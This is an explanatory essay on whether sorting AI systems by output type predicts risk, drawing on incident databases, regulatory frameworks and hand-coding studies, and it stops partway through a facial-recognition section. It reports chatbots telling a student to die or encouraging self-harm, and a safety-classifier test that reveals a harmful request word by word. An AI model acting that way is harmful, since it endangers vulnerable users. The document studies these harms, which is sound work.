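# Does sorting AI risk by type of output hold up against real incidents?

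## What does it mean to say that some kinds of AI output are inherently safer?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems produce different kinds of output. A spam filter labels an email, a photo app sharpens a blurred picture, and a chatbot writes a new paragraph. Some rules and company risk frameworks sort systems by these differences and set lighter requirements for those that label or improve than for those that create. Few people state the idea behind this practice, which is that a label or score is less dangerous than new text, so systems that only label must be inherently safer. Records of AI systems that have hurt people make it possible to test this idea, but its terms need exact definitions first because writers on the subject use "output", "predictive" and "generative" in more than one sense.

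### Output types

A system's output type can be a judgment about an input, an altered copy of the input, or new content. Engineers call a system that outputs judgments discriminative because it tells cases apart. Policy writers usually call it predictive, even when it doesn't predict the future. Recognition, scoring and recommendation systems are all discriminative.

| System | What it delivers | Everyday example |
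|---|---|---|
| Recognition | A label saying what or who is in an image, recording or sensor reading | A phone that unlocks when the camera matches its owner's face |
| Scoring | A number or risk class for a person or case, on which a decision rests | A credit score |
| Recommendation | A ranking of existing items for one user | The row of suggested films on a streaming service |
| Enhancement | A cleaned, sharpened or reconstructed version of the input | Noise removal on a phone call |
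| Generative | New text, images, audio, video, code or designs | A chatbot that drafts a letter |

A recommendation system estimates how well existing films or posts suit a user and sorts them by that estimate, although the resulting feed can look like something the system made. The OECD (2022), an intergovernmental economic organisation, puts recommender systems under "personalisation" in its framework for classifying AI systems, and notes that the output of such systems is usually a ranking.

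Output type is also different from medium, though the usual term for output type, "output modality", blurs the two. *Generative AI Models* (2024), a survey of risks for industry and public authorities, uses "output modalities" to mean text, image and video. Given a photograph, one system can name the person in it, another can sharpen it, and a third can use it to make a picture of that person somewhere they have never been. All three systems work with images, but they have different output types.

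The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) list four outputs: predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. Under the guidelines, a recommendation may be a suggestion, such as which candidate to hire, that a human then evaluates. If an organisation applies the suggestion automatically, it becomes a decision. The software may be identical in both cases, so "decision" here describes what people do with an output, not a separate type of output.

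### Modelling the label and modelling the data

The words "discriminative" and "generative" come from statistics, where they describe two ways of building a classifier. Take the spam filter. Call the words of an email x and the label (spam or not spam) y. A discriminative model estimates p(y|x), the probability of the label given the email, and nothing else. The standard simple case is logistic regression, which adds up weights:

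log [ p(spam | x) / p(not spam | x) ] = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x on the right is 1 if a certain word occurs and 0 if it does not. Suppose the starting value b₀ is −2, the word "prize" has a weight of 3 and "meeting" has a weight of −2. An email that contains "prize" but not "meeting" gets a sum of 1, which converts to a 73% probability of spam. If "meeting" occurs as well, the sum falls to −1 and the probability to 27%. Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit emails that people have already labelled.

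A generative model estimates how often each kind of email occurs and what it looks like. Naive Bayes, the textbook example, records how common each word is in spam and in ordinary mail, then uses those frequencies to infer the label. Say 30% of all mail is spam, and "prize" occurs in 20% of spam and 1% of the rest. Then 6% of all mail is spam containing "prize", 0.7% is ordinary mail containing it, and an email with the word is spam with a probability of 6/6.7, or about 90%. The method is called "naive" because it assumes that words occur independently of each other.

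Naive Bayes and logistic regression both output a label, but someone could also use naive Bayes to write a crude imitation of a spam email, by drawing words at the frequencies found in spam. Logistic regression cannot do this, because its weights separate spam from other email without describing either. Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan showed that generative classifiers such as naive Bayes approach their best performance with less data, while discriminative ones such as logistic regression have lower error once there is enough data. *Discriminative classification with generative features* (2025) restates this result.

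The contrast is less clear for modern systems. A language model estimates the probability of the next word given the words so far, which is also a conditional probability. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), a legal study of copyright, makes the same point about both families. According to the study, the practical difference is that a discriminative system returns one answer from a set of possible ones, while a generative system has many reasonable answers to the same input.

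The statistical and policy meanings of "generative" are easy to confuse. The OECD framework distinguishes discriminative models, which output predictions, from generative models, which output "artefacts", but its examples of generative models include naive Bayes, which people mostly use to produce labels. Here, a generative system is one that delivers new content, whatever mathematics it uses.

Discriminative models, which estimate p(y|x) directly, are not safe for that reason alone. The OECD describes them as more robust than generative models and better with outliers. *Safer Classification by Synthesis* (2017) argues instead that nobody knows what a discriminative classifier of road signs will do with a picture of an elephant, and that such classifiers can give wrong answers with high confidence on inputs unlike their training data. It proposes using a generative model for each class. *Safety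 Reconstructed* (2026) extends this argument to "guard" models, which label chatbot conversations as safe or unsafe. It tested several of them by revealing a request about a credit card word by word. The models trained to predict the verdict directly predicted danger with high confidence as soon as a harmful-looking pattern appeared, even a spurious one. All the systems in these comparisons output labels, so the comparisons cannot settle whether labels are safer than essays, but they do remove one reason for thinking so.

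### A strong claim and a weak one

"Inherently safer" has a strong and a weak reading. The strong reading is that output type alone determines how dangerous a system is, whoever uses it and for what. The weak reading is that output type predicts the kind of harm or its likelihood, but other factors also matter.

The weak claim has open defenders. *AI in Regulation*, guidance for regulators from New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation, pairs each type with a typical failure: predictive systems repeat the biases of past decisions, and generative systems produce confident falsehoods. *A First-Principles Based Risk Assessment Framework and the IEEE P3396 Standard* (2025), written to inform a standard of the engineers' association IEEE, applies the same idea inside generative AI and ties different kinds of generated information to different risks. It is hard to dispute that output type indicates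 something about the kind of harm, since a credit score cannot libel anyone. But this would justify lighter scrutiny only if the weak claim also held for the likelihood or severity of harm.

No regulator or researcher appears to defend the strong claim explicitly. It is mostly an unstated assumption behind rules that cover content-generating systems and leave out others. But a rule can have that scope without making the assumption. A rule on labelling fake videos, for example, covers only generative systems because they make the videos.

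The closest thing to a written ranking comes from the chipmaker NVIDIA. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company gives its models a preliminary risk score from 1 to 5, which is the highest of separate scores for capabilities, intended use and autonomy. Much of the capabilities scale reads like a sort by output type. Object detection and recommendation engines score 1, text generation and image synthesis score 2, and image manipulation scores 3. But biometric identification, a recognition task, scores 4, and machine translation, which produces new sentences, scores 1. Because intended use also counts, an object detector that monitors stock in a shop ranks low, while one that detects surgical instruments ranks higher.

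Those two examples refute the strong claim as a universal statement. *Risks and harms*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, gives another pair of tools that both return a suggestion or a ranking. Software that suggests reordering goods when stock runs low can at worst delay a delivery, while a tool that prioritises job applicants may deny people work and discriminate unlawfully. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework* (2025) even makes "use" the primary determinant of possible risks. Output type could still be a good enough guide to build rules on. Many useful rules rest on rough guides, so the arguments for it deserve careful consideration.

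### The case for the claim

A discriminative system has a bounded set of outputs, whereas nobody can list everything a chatbot might say. A spam filter, for example, can only answer "spam" or "not spam", so it can only go wrong by hiding a wanted email or letting an unwanted one through. Its developer can count both kinds of error and decide which is worse.

Jennifer Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2025) make the most careful version of the argument from testing in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, though they otherwise want rules to follow uses and consequences. They define predictive systems as task-specific. Developers begin with a task, collect inputs with the right answers (the "ground truth"), and build a model that reproduces those answers. They define generative systems as the product of self-supervision, in which the answers come from the training data itself.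 For a language model, developers mask words in a text and train the model to fill them in. The model has no specific task beyond that.

A system with a known task is simple to test. A lender with records of 10,000 old loans can build a model on 8,000 of them, run it on the other 2,000, and compare its predictions with what the borrowers did. It can repeat the comparison by sex or ethnic group to see whether the errors affect some groups more than others. Jennifer Wang and colleagues argue that tests of this sort have an obvious target, cover the inputs the system will receive, and give the same results when another evaluator repeats them. Tests of generative systems have none of these properties. Evaluators test general abilities such as reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions, and the scores are often only weakly linked to any real task. Prompting and later adjustment can then change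 how the same model behaves.

Responsibility is also clearer for predictive systems. The developer usually knows the system's final use and often works with the customer, so both can foresee most of the harm it might do. The maker of a general-purpose model cannot foresee everything that others will build with it.

Generative AI is also easier to misuse, because swindlers and harassers can use new content in ways they can't use a label. Predictive systems hardly raised the problems of cloned voices, faked videos and libellous text. Jennifer Wang and colleagues attribute the risk of catastrophe, such as help with biological weapons, only to generative AI.

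These are good reasons, but not all of them are about output type. The argument from testing depends on how developers built the system. If a bank adapts a language model to return only "approve" or "deny", the model has just two possible outputs, and by output type it is a scoring system. Jennifer Wang and colleagues would still call it generative, and its answers may still change with the wording of the prompt. The argument from boundedness does not work for enhancement systems, because a sharpened photograph can take an enormous number of forms. The case for their safety has to rest on how close the output is to the original.

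Limiting a system to a few possible outputs also doesn't limit their consequences, for example when one of those outputs is "deny". Testing can show that a system performs its task without showing whether performing it does harm. In *How to spot real value in AI*, Murray reports a talk at MIT in which the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan said that mass surveillance with facial recognition "now works really, really well", and that this is part of the reason it is harmful.

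### The case that predictive systems are worse

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reverse the usual ranking in *AI Snake Oil* (2024). They write that predictive AI "often does not work at all" and that many of its flaws are inherent, but they are cautiously optimistic about generative AI. They mainly criticize attempts to predict people's lives, such as whether a defendant will commit a crime or an applicant will do well in a job. In one example, three defendants have the same age and record. One is remorseful, another was wrongly arrested, and the third intends to finish what he started. A risk tool that uses only age and record must give all three the same score.

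*Against Predictive Optimization*, by Angelina Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), makes the longer argument. They define predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict a person's future outcome and then basing a decision about that person on the prediction. They went through 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 systems that could fit the definition, and examined eight influential ones for seven flaws. They conclude that any such system should be presumed illegitimate until its developer shows how it avoids the flaws. In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, they write that predictive optimization fails "on its own terms".

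Several of the flaws weaken the argument from testing. The ground truth may measure the wrong thing. ImpactPro, a program for choosing patients who need extra care, predicted healthcare costs, which are a poor stand-in for needs when some groups get less treatment. A high score on a held-out set would not have revealed that problem. The conditions of use may also differ from those of the test. Epic, a large health-records company, claimed that its tool for predicting sepsis had an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. (AUC is the chance that the tool ranks a random patient who has the condition above a random one who does not, so 0.5 is guessing.) Hundreds of hospitals used the tool before outside researchers measured an AUC of 0.63. People also respond to scores. A proposal to give kidneys to the patients likely to live longest after a transplant would have rewarded patients whose kidneys failed young.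 *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025) argues more generally that an isolated prediction task is the wrong thing to evaluate when the system's purpose is to change what happens to people.

Still, this does not reverse the strong claim by making generative output inherently safer than prediction. A spam filter and a stock counter fall outside predictive optimization, because nobody uses them to decide a person's future. Angelina Wang and colleagues condemn a use of AI, and a language model that predicts job performance would fall under their criticism too. The facial recognition example does not fit "does not work" either, because the problem there is that the technology works. Nor do Narayanan and Kapoor treat generative AI as safe. Before their book appeared, Kapoor told VentureBeat that generative AI needed more guardrails. *AI Scams Are the Point*, a review in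 The New Republic, objects that their concern with what works leaves out who controls the technology and to what ends.

Part of the disagreement is about what "worse" means. In a Princeton Engineering interview about *AI Snake Oil*, Narayanan asked which AI has the most impact on people's lives and answered, "By far, predictive AI." He was speaking of systems already in wide use two years after ChatGPT appeared, and he gave no count. People who worry more about generative systems often have in mind harms that are rare or have not happened yet. A California State Assembly committee paper contrasts the "concrete, common risks" of automated decision systems with the risks of the most advanced general models, which include help with biological and chemical weapons. Both views can be true, because a class of systems can cause most of today's harm without being capable of the worst harm.

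### A test for any sort

*The Switch, the Ladder, and the Matrix* (2024), a study of how to classify AI systems for governance, compares risk-based schemes to ladders whose rungs represent levels of potential harm. Regulators cannot observe potential harm directly. Output type can serve as a stand-in for it, as can training compute or field of use, and we can judge a stand-in by asking four questions.

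When systems in the "safe" class fail, they should hurt people less severely than systems in the "risky" class do. Otherwise, sorting them this way doesn't help the regulator.

The safe class should also contain few serious harms. This is a separate requirement because a class can be safer per use and still cause most of the harm. If labelling systems did a tenth as much harm per use as other systems but people used them fifty times as often, they would do five times as much harm in total.

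Two people who classify a system by its type of output before it goes into service should reach the same answer. The EU's line between a recommendation and a decision may not meet this standard, because it depends on whether a human will really evaluate the suggestion, and that may become clear only later.

Finally, a company should not be able to avoid a risk category by relabelling its system. Jennifer Wang and colleagues give the example of the EU's law on genetically modified crops, which targeted recombinant DNA technology. Seed producers instead used chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations, and got crops with the traits they wanted at comparable or even greater risk. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) warns that AI developers may similarly split up or rebrand a high-risk system to stay under a threshold. This could be quite easy when systems are sorted by output type.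 A firm could have a generative model write ten thousand sales messages in advance, then deploy only the program that picks one for each customer, which is a recommendation system.

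## What do the incident databases show, and how far can their counts be trusted?

Whether systems that only label are safer depends partly on how badly people get hurt when such a system fails, and on how much serious harm the whole class does. The obvious places to look are four public collections of AI incidents. They rely mostly on news stories, because companies seldom have to tell the public when their AI hurts someone. The EU's AI Act and a Californian law on the most advanced models include duties to report serious incidents to government bodies, but Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that nobody has to publish the reports.

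### How the collections work

The AI Incident Database (AIID) depends on volunteers who send in links, mostly to news articles. Human editors merge the reports of one event into one numbered incident. The editors accept alleged harms and near misses, so an accusation in a lawsuit can count before a court has ruled on it. In spring 2026, Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents and 5,866 submissions, and 123 named people had sent 4,932 of those submissions. Most contributors send in stories they happen to read, and only some search for cases with keyword alerts, so the record partly reflects the reading habits of a small group.

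AIAAIC, short for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies, also relies on people to submit and review cases. It defines an incident as a sudden event that becomes public and amounts to a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) note in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* that harms that build up over months without one triggering event are unlikely to appear in either database.

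The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the monitor uses software instead of volunteers and editors to find and classify incidents. Event Registry, a news platform, processes more than 150,000 articles a day, groups them into events and tags each event with related concepts. The monitor takes in only events tagged as AI. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated news. The models also classify the individual articles this way, and the event gets the most common label. Another model writes a summary, fills in details such as country and type of harm from three of the articles, and checks whether the event is already recorded.

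Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor, about ten times the AIID's total. Some of the difference is duplication. The software adds new articles to an event for only four days, so a later article, such as one about a lawsuit, is likely to become a separate event.

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, give an idea of how much duplication and doubtful material the OECD monitor contains. They screened its records again, kept only those in which an AI system had contributed to actual harm, and merged them with the AIID and AIAAIC, counting an episode and its later lawsuits as one incident. This left 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026, of which 2,872 came from the AIID and AIAAIC and 6,129 from the OECD monitor. The monitor alone had listed more than 9,000 incidents some months earlier, so the screening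 and merging must have removed roughly a third of them or more.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to label the AIID's reports by kind of risk, cause, severity and tier under the EU's AI Act, and collects no cases of its own. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) describes a June 2026 export of 1,498 incidents. For each incident, the model rated the severity of ten kinds of harm from 0 to 5, with separate ratings for direct, indirect and inferred harm, which makes 30 ratings per incident.

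### A label for the system's task

The OECD's "AI system task" field is the closest thing to an output-type label in these collections. Its values include recognition and object detection; forecasting and prediction; organisation and recommenders; and content generation. These correspond roughly to recognition, scoring, recommendation and generative systems. Chatbots have their own value. "Goal-driven organisation", which the monitor uses for self-driving cars, matches no output type, and none of these values fits an enhancement system. The OECD modelled the monitor's fields on its framework for classifying AI systems.

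Nobody seems to have published a tally of the whole OECD *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* by this field. Mengesha and colleagues used it only as a filter to pick out chatbot cases, and the website lets users download no more than 100 results at a time. In a very small sample, the 16 newest consecutive entries on a late February 2026 copy of the monitor, ten were labelled only "content generation". Four had the label "goal-driven organisation", one of them together with recognition. One had recognition alone, and one combined recommenders with forecasting.

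Two days of news are too little to estimate a share, but the entries show a problem with the task field, which describes the system in the story and may have little to do with how the harm came about. One "content generation" entry concerns Dutch writers who objected to Meta training its models on their books. Another concerns a security fault in which old Google access keys had begun to give strangers access to Gemini. A "recognition" entry concerns Samsung televisions that identified what people were watching, and the complaint was that Samsung collected the data without proper consent. Even a full tally by task would therefore include many harms that neither a wrong label nor a harmful text caused.

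### What the counts show

In the TIME article *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, Booth (2026) writes that reported AIID incidents grew by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the 2024 total. The commonly cited yearly totals are 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025.

Totals for recent years keep growing, however. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the 148 entries that the AIID added between May and July 2026. Of these, only 91 are dated 2026, while 41 are dated 2025, 12 are older and four have no date. A count of 2025 incidents by date of event would therefore have risen by 41 in three months, more than a year after some of the events.

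The mix of systems has also changed. According to Booth, autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation were among the systems that appeared most often in AIID reports before 2023. Since then, incidents involving deepfake video (realistic fake footage of real people) have outnumbered those involving all three combined. Reports of people using AI maliciously, mainly for scams and disinformation, grew eightfold from 2022, while reports of discrimination and AI-generated misinformation fell in 2025.

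The MIT labels show a similar pattern across the whole database. In the export that Giudici and colleagues used, malicious actors account for 567 of the 1,498 incidents, or 38%. Failures and limitations of AI systems account for 314, discrimination and toxic content for 243, misinformation for 196, privacy and security for 112, human-computer interaction for 42, and social, economic and environmental harm for 24. These categories cannot replace output type, because "discrimination and toxicity" could cover both a biased hiring score and a racist chatbot reply.

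The OECD (2026) team reported at the AAAI conference that the number of incidents was rising but that their share of all AI news events was stable. According to the monitor's website, the share has fallen. Either way, incidents have grown no faster than news about AI. The team has also sorted the monitor's entries into 14 themes, among them synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. According to the OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), some themes take up a growing share of coverage, some a shrinking one, and others come and go.

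A theme's share of coverage can fall even as its number of stories rises, because all the shares must add up to 100%. If a theme goes from 100 stories out of 1,000 to 150 out of 3,000, its share falls from 10% to 5%. Reports about scoring systems could therefore make up a shrinking share of coverage without becoming rarer.

Atherton, an editor at the database, sorted the 148 entries from May to July 2026 into ten groups by theme. The last column below roughly matches each group to output types.

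| Group | Entries | Nearest output type |
|---|---|---|
| Scams, impersonation and fraud | 27 | Generative |
| Political influence | 25 | Generative |
| Errors in legal, policy and press documents | 19 | Generative |
| Synthetic sexual images | 12 | Generative |
| Other synthetic media, identity and privacy | 12 | Generative |
| Chatbots and self-harm, violence or bad advice | 11 | Generative |
| Vehicles, robots and other physical systems | 18 | Mixed, with much recognition |
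| Public-sector power and institutional decisions | 8 | Mostly recognition and scoring |
| Jobs, prices and profiling | 5 | Mostly scoring |
| Agents and cybersecurity | 11 | Mostly generative models that take actions |

The mainly generative groups contain about 106 entries, or 72%. The physical, public-sector and economic groups contain 31, or 21%. The agentic group contains the other 11.

Some entries are in the wrong group for this purpose. The political group includes a case in which the chatbot Grok dismissed a real video of Benjamin Netanyahu as a deepfake, so a generative system was doing a recognition task. The public-sector group includes a complaint that engineers had run Indian students' data through Gemini. A complaint about AI editing of a spokeswoman's voice is close to enhancement, but it is in a group of mostly synthetic media. None of the 148 titles identifies a recommendation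 feed as a cause, although several mention fake videos or advertisements on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok or Reddit, where ranking systems determine much of what people see.

Atherton warns readers not to treat the groups as measures of how often harms occur, and the Kosovo entries illustrate the problem. Reports of fake election videos led him to search the local press and then work backwards in time, looking for cases that foreign media had ignored. Judging by the titles, 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, and 14 of those are in the political group, so one editor's search supplied more than half of that group's 25 entries. Excluding the Kosovo entries hardly changes the overall balance, because 91 of the other 133 entries, or 68%, still fall in the generative groups. But Atherton says that research choices also shaped the numbers for autonomous vehicles and chatbots, and nobody can remove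 those effects by reading titles.

### Two studies that coded the cases by hand

Li and colleagues studied only generative AI incidents, which they drew from the AIID and AIAAIC. They left out the OECD's monitor because software curates it and its definition of an incident is broader. They kept only cases in which a generative system was at fault, which left 499 incidents. Two of the researchers practised on a random tenth of these, coded the rest independently, and settled all disagreements by discussion. For each incident they recorded the medium, up to two harms, the people harmed, and every failure that contributed.

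Text was the most common medium, with 219 incidents, followed by images (93), video (76) and audio (49), and 62 incidents involved several media. Malicious use contributed to 198 incidents, or two in five. "Hallucination", in which a system presents falsehoods as facts, contributed to 56. Most of the incidents harmed people who had not used the system, such as the woman shown in a fake nude or the company that paid a scammer who used a cloned voice.

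An earlier study of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI found that most cases harmed the system's direct user and involved no malice. Li and colleagues conclude that generative AI causes different harms from older systems. If they are right, this supports the weak version of the claim about output type, at least for the kind of harm. Part of the difference may come from method, though, because the earlier study used language models to label its cases. Li and colleagues also coded the worst plausible outcome when a report left the harm unclear. For example, when a chatbot persuaded someone to have their dog put down, they assumed that the advice was wrong.

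*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead selects cases by the victim's age, covering 1,331 incidents in which AI harmed, or could credibly have harmed, someone under 18. The systems include image generators, companion chatbots and a school weapons detector that mistook a bag of crisps for a gun. The OECD's monitor supplied 1,143 of the cases, AIAAIC 141 and the AIID 47. Two coders labelled each incident with one harm to the child, one harm to wider society and one main failure.

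The largest group, with 779 incidents, involved failures in how people deployed, governed or used the system, such as putting a chatbot for adults into an app with many teenage users. Misuse accounted for 297, faults in the model's behaviour for 196, and failures in handling data for 59. Deliberate malice was the main failure in 17% of cases, against 40% in the study of generative AI, but the two percentages are not comparable because Li and colleagues recorded every contributing failure and Jiao and colleagues recorded only the most direct one.

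The harms to children show how reporting can favour one output type. Jiao and colleagues coded 316 cases as sexualisation and 79 as addiction or compulsive use. Image generators are behind many sexualisation cases, while compulsive use is a common complaint about feeds and companion chatbots. A fake nude that circulates at a school has a date, a victim and often a police report, so it is easier to report than compulsive use, which develops in private over months. The researchers warn that "prevalence" in their study means frequency among reported cases, and that the ranking does not show sexualisation to be the greater harm.

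### Why a count is not a risk

Any raw count mixes three quantities, as Mengesha and colleagues explain. One is exposure, meaning how much people use a type of system, which one can measure in decisions, users or hours. The others are the rate at which use leads to harm and the share of harms that someone reports. Multiplied together, they give the count:

reported incidents = exposure × harm rate × reporting rate

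Here is a hypothetical comparison of two types of system.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 10 million | 1 million |
| Harm rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Harms | 1,000 | 100 |
| Share of harms reported | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 |
| Reported incidents | 10 | 50 |

Types A and B are equally dangerous per decision, and type A has harmed ten times as many people, but someone who looked only at a database would think type B was five times as dangerous.

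The same reasoning applies to the AIID entries from May to July 2026. The mainly generative groups have 3.4 times as many entries as the physical, public-sector and economic groups. If journalists and contributors were 3.4 times as likely to pick up a generative harm, the two sides would have caused the same number of harms. Nobody knows the real ratio, but a difference of that size could easily arise. An event enters a database only if someone notices the harm, recognises that AI played a part, keeps a record and passes it on, and the database then picks up the report and the event fits its definition. If 80% of one type's harms get through each of these six steps, and 50% of another's, 26% of the first type's harms will reach the database but fewer than 2% of the second's.

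Mengesha and colleagues say the databases are likely to include a chatbot's shocking reply that goes viral, or a fatal crash involving a self-driving car. Their example of a case likely to be missing from the databases is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises residents of certain postcodes. No single applicant can afford to fight it, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model.

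Output type probably contributes to this difference. A fake video is evidence that someone used a generative system, although dozens of the AIID's recent titles still include the qualifier "purportedly". A refused loan could result from a score, a fixed rule or a clerk's opinion, and the applicant usually can't find out which. But generative harms can also be underreported. Li and colleagues suspect that people often hide their use of generative AI at work or university, and that companies have little reason to report problems they find during development.

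Companies rarely fill these gaps. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 of their incidents with the filings that US-listed companies must make for investors, and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2%. Two cases from November 2024 involved Google's parent company, Alphabet. The Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search ranking cut visits to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%. Alphabet's filings had warned investors about the first kind of harm but not the second.

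Search terms add another bias. The OECD names artificial intelligence, machine learning, generative AI, self-driving cars and facial recognition as starting concepts for its monitor. The list is not complete, but a story about a welfare office's "formula" or a bank's "credit check" will enter the monitor only if the news platform attaches one of the general tags. The word "AI" can also bring in stories about ordinary software. In February 2026 the monitor recorded an AI incident when Ford recalled about 4.4 million vehicles over a software defect that could disable trailer lights and brakes.

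With good data, researchers can separate exposure from harm. American regulators require companies to report certain crashes of self-driving vehicles, so the share of these crashes that gets reported should be high and fairly steady. Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 such reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025, most of them about property damage. They estimated that the vehicles drove 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. The number of reports nearly doubled, but the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 reports per million miles.

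The 2025 mileage is an extrapolation from figures published by Waymo, the largest operator, and from two estimates of its share of all driverless miles, 49% and 68%. The rate is about 4.4 using only the lower share and about 7.5 using only the higher one, so it fell in either case.

Self-harm involving chatbots is harder to measure. Mengesha and colleagues searched for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The AIID had two matches for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The OECD's monitor had eight for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but one and three remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles.

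They then estimated the true numbers from OpenAI's figures on how often users discuss suicide and how often its models respond badly. The number of conversations in which people sought such support rose from 4 million to 12 million, while the number with bad responses rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, so the share of bad responses fell from 60% to 33%. These estimates are rough because they assume that all chatbots behave like OpenAI's, but they suggest that the harm grew by a factor of about 1.7, much less than the number of matches in either database did.

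Entries also differ greatly in size. One entry in the May to July batch covers more than 8,000 Discord users whom an automated moderation system reportedly banned over harmless images. Another covers a single $13,000 extortion scam that used an imitation of a daughter's voice. Another entry covers Google's earthquake alerts, which failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people in Turkey in 2023. Entries about generative AI can be large too. One concerns a man who allegedly published hundreds of albums of deepfake pornography. Counting people instead of entries would give the Discord case 8,000 times the weight of the scam, but a wrongful ban usually does much less harm than extortion.

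Despite these problems, a count can serve as a minimum, as Mengesha and colleagues use it, because the true number of harms can't be lower than the number of real cases on record. A minimum is useful for testing the claim that labels are inherently safer. Enough well-documented cases of serious harm from recognition or scoring systems would refute that claim, but a lack of entries about such systems would not confirm it.

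### Do people label the cases in the same way?

Comparing the severity of harms across output types requires that different people rate the same incident similarly. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small test of this. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the reports on ten AIID incidents and rated them separately, using only what the reports contained. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa:

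kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The weights make larger gaps between ratings count more, so ratings of 1 and 4 add nine times as much disagreement as ratings of 2 and 3.

The kappa for severity was 0.31, meaning the reviewers disagreed only 31% less than they would have by chance. It was 0.56 for the incident's tier under the EU's AI Act, which depends largely on what people use a system for. The severity figure rests on 100 pairs of ratings, ten per incident. The tier figure rests on only ten pairs, so one changed rating could have moved it considerably.

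The low figure for severity may not be entirely the reviewers' fault, because kappa tends to be low when nearly all ratings are the same and chance agreement is therefore high. Ratings in the tracker do cluster at the bottom of the scale. For direct financial harm, Giudici and colleagues found that 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents were rated 1 and only ten were rated 5. Even so, anyone using the ratings to show that one output type causes worse harm would be relying on distinctions that two experts often drew differently.

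MIT also tested eight language models against the ratings that the two reviewers agreed on after discussion. Several matched or beat the human level of agreement on severity, but four had a kappa below zero on the AI Act tier, which is worse than chance. After the researchers added clarifications to the instructions, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached the human level on every label. They had developed the clarifications on the same ten incidents, so the improvement may be smaller on new cases, and they plan to check this on incidents they have set aside. Anyone counting how many past harms a use-based rule would have covered faces the same difficulty with the tiers.

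Jiao and colleagues had two people independently code a random 150 of their child-related incidents. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.73 for the type of harm and 0.67 for the type of failure, below the 0.80 that researchers usually want before drawing firm conclusions. Agreement on whether to flag a case as a worst-case assumption was lower still, with a kappa of 0.58. The coders had most trouble separating careless from malicious use, and breaches of rules from breaches of social expectations. Jiao and colleagues therefore call their findings about failures provisional.

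Agreement was much higher for the 9,001 merged incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 label each incident's type of risk, its victims, the level at which the harm arose, and the companies involved. The kappa between the model and a human coder was 0.92 on a sample of 100 incidents. The kappa between the model and a smaller one from the same company was 0.88 to 0.90 for the type of risk. This second comparison is weaker evidence because two related models can make the same mistakes.

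The contrast with MIT's pilot also makes sense because the tasks differed. Deciding whether an incident involves fraud or a privacy breach is easier than deciding how severe it was, particularly from a news report with little detail about what happened to the victim afterwards.

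## How do recognition systems cause serious harm?

Some failures of recognition systems have led to lawsuits or official investigations, which show what happened in more detail than most news reports do. Police use of facial recognition is especially well documented, because a wrongful arrest produces a warrant, a jail record and often a court case.

### From a photograph to an arrest

Police use face search when they have a picture of a suspect but no name. An officer submits the picture, called the probe image, to software that finds the face and converts it into a template, a set of numbers describing its features. The software compares this template with those of all the faces in a gallery, such as a state's mugshots and driving-licence photos, and gives each pair a similarity score. It then returns a list of the most similar faces, called candidates. If one of them seems to match, officers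 should find other evidence before asking a judge for an arrest warrant.

The similarity score is easy to misread. Police arrested Robert Dillon, a Florida man, after a false match. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, represents him, and its *First Amended Complaint* (2026) explains that the score measures how close two templates are, so a score of 93% does not mean a 93% chance that the photos show the same person. The software also looks for the most similar faces even when the culprit isn't in the gallery, in which case every candidate is wrong.

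How far to trust a candidate therefore depends on the gallery as well as on the software. Suppose, hypothetically, that a gallery holds 1,000,000 people and that the software wrongly matches two different people once in every 100,000 comparisons. One search makes a million comparisons, so on average it returns:

1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10 false candidates

Suppose also that the culprit is in the gallery half the time, and that the software finds him 90% of the time when he is. An average search then returns 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 true candidates along with the 10 false ones. The chance that a given candidate is the culprit is:

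0.45 / (0.45 + 10) ≈ 4%

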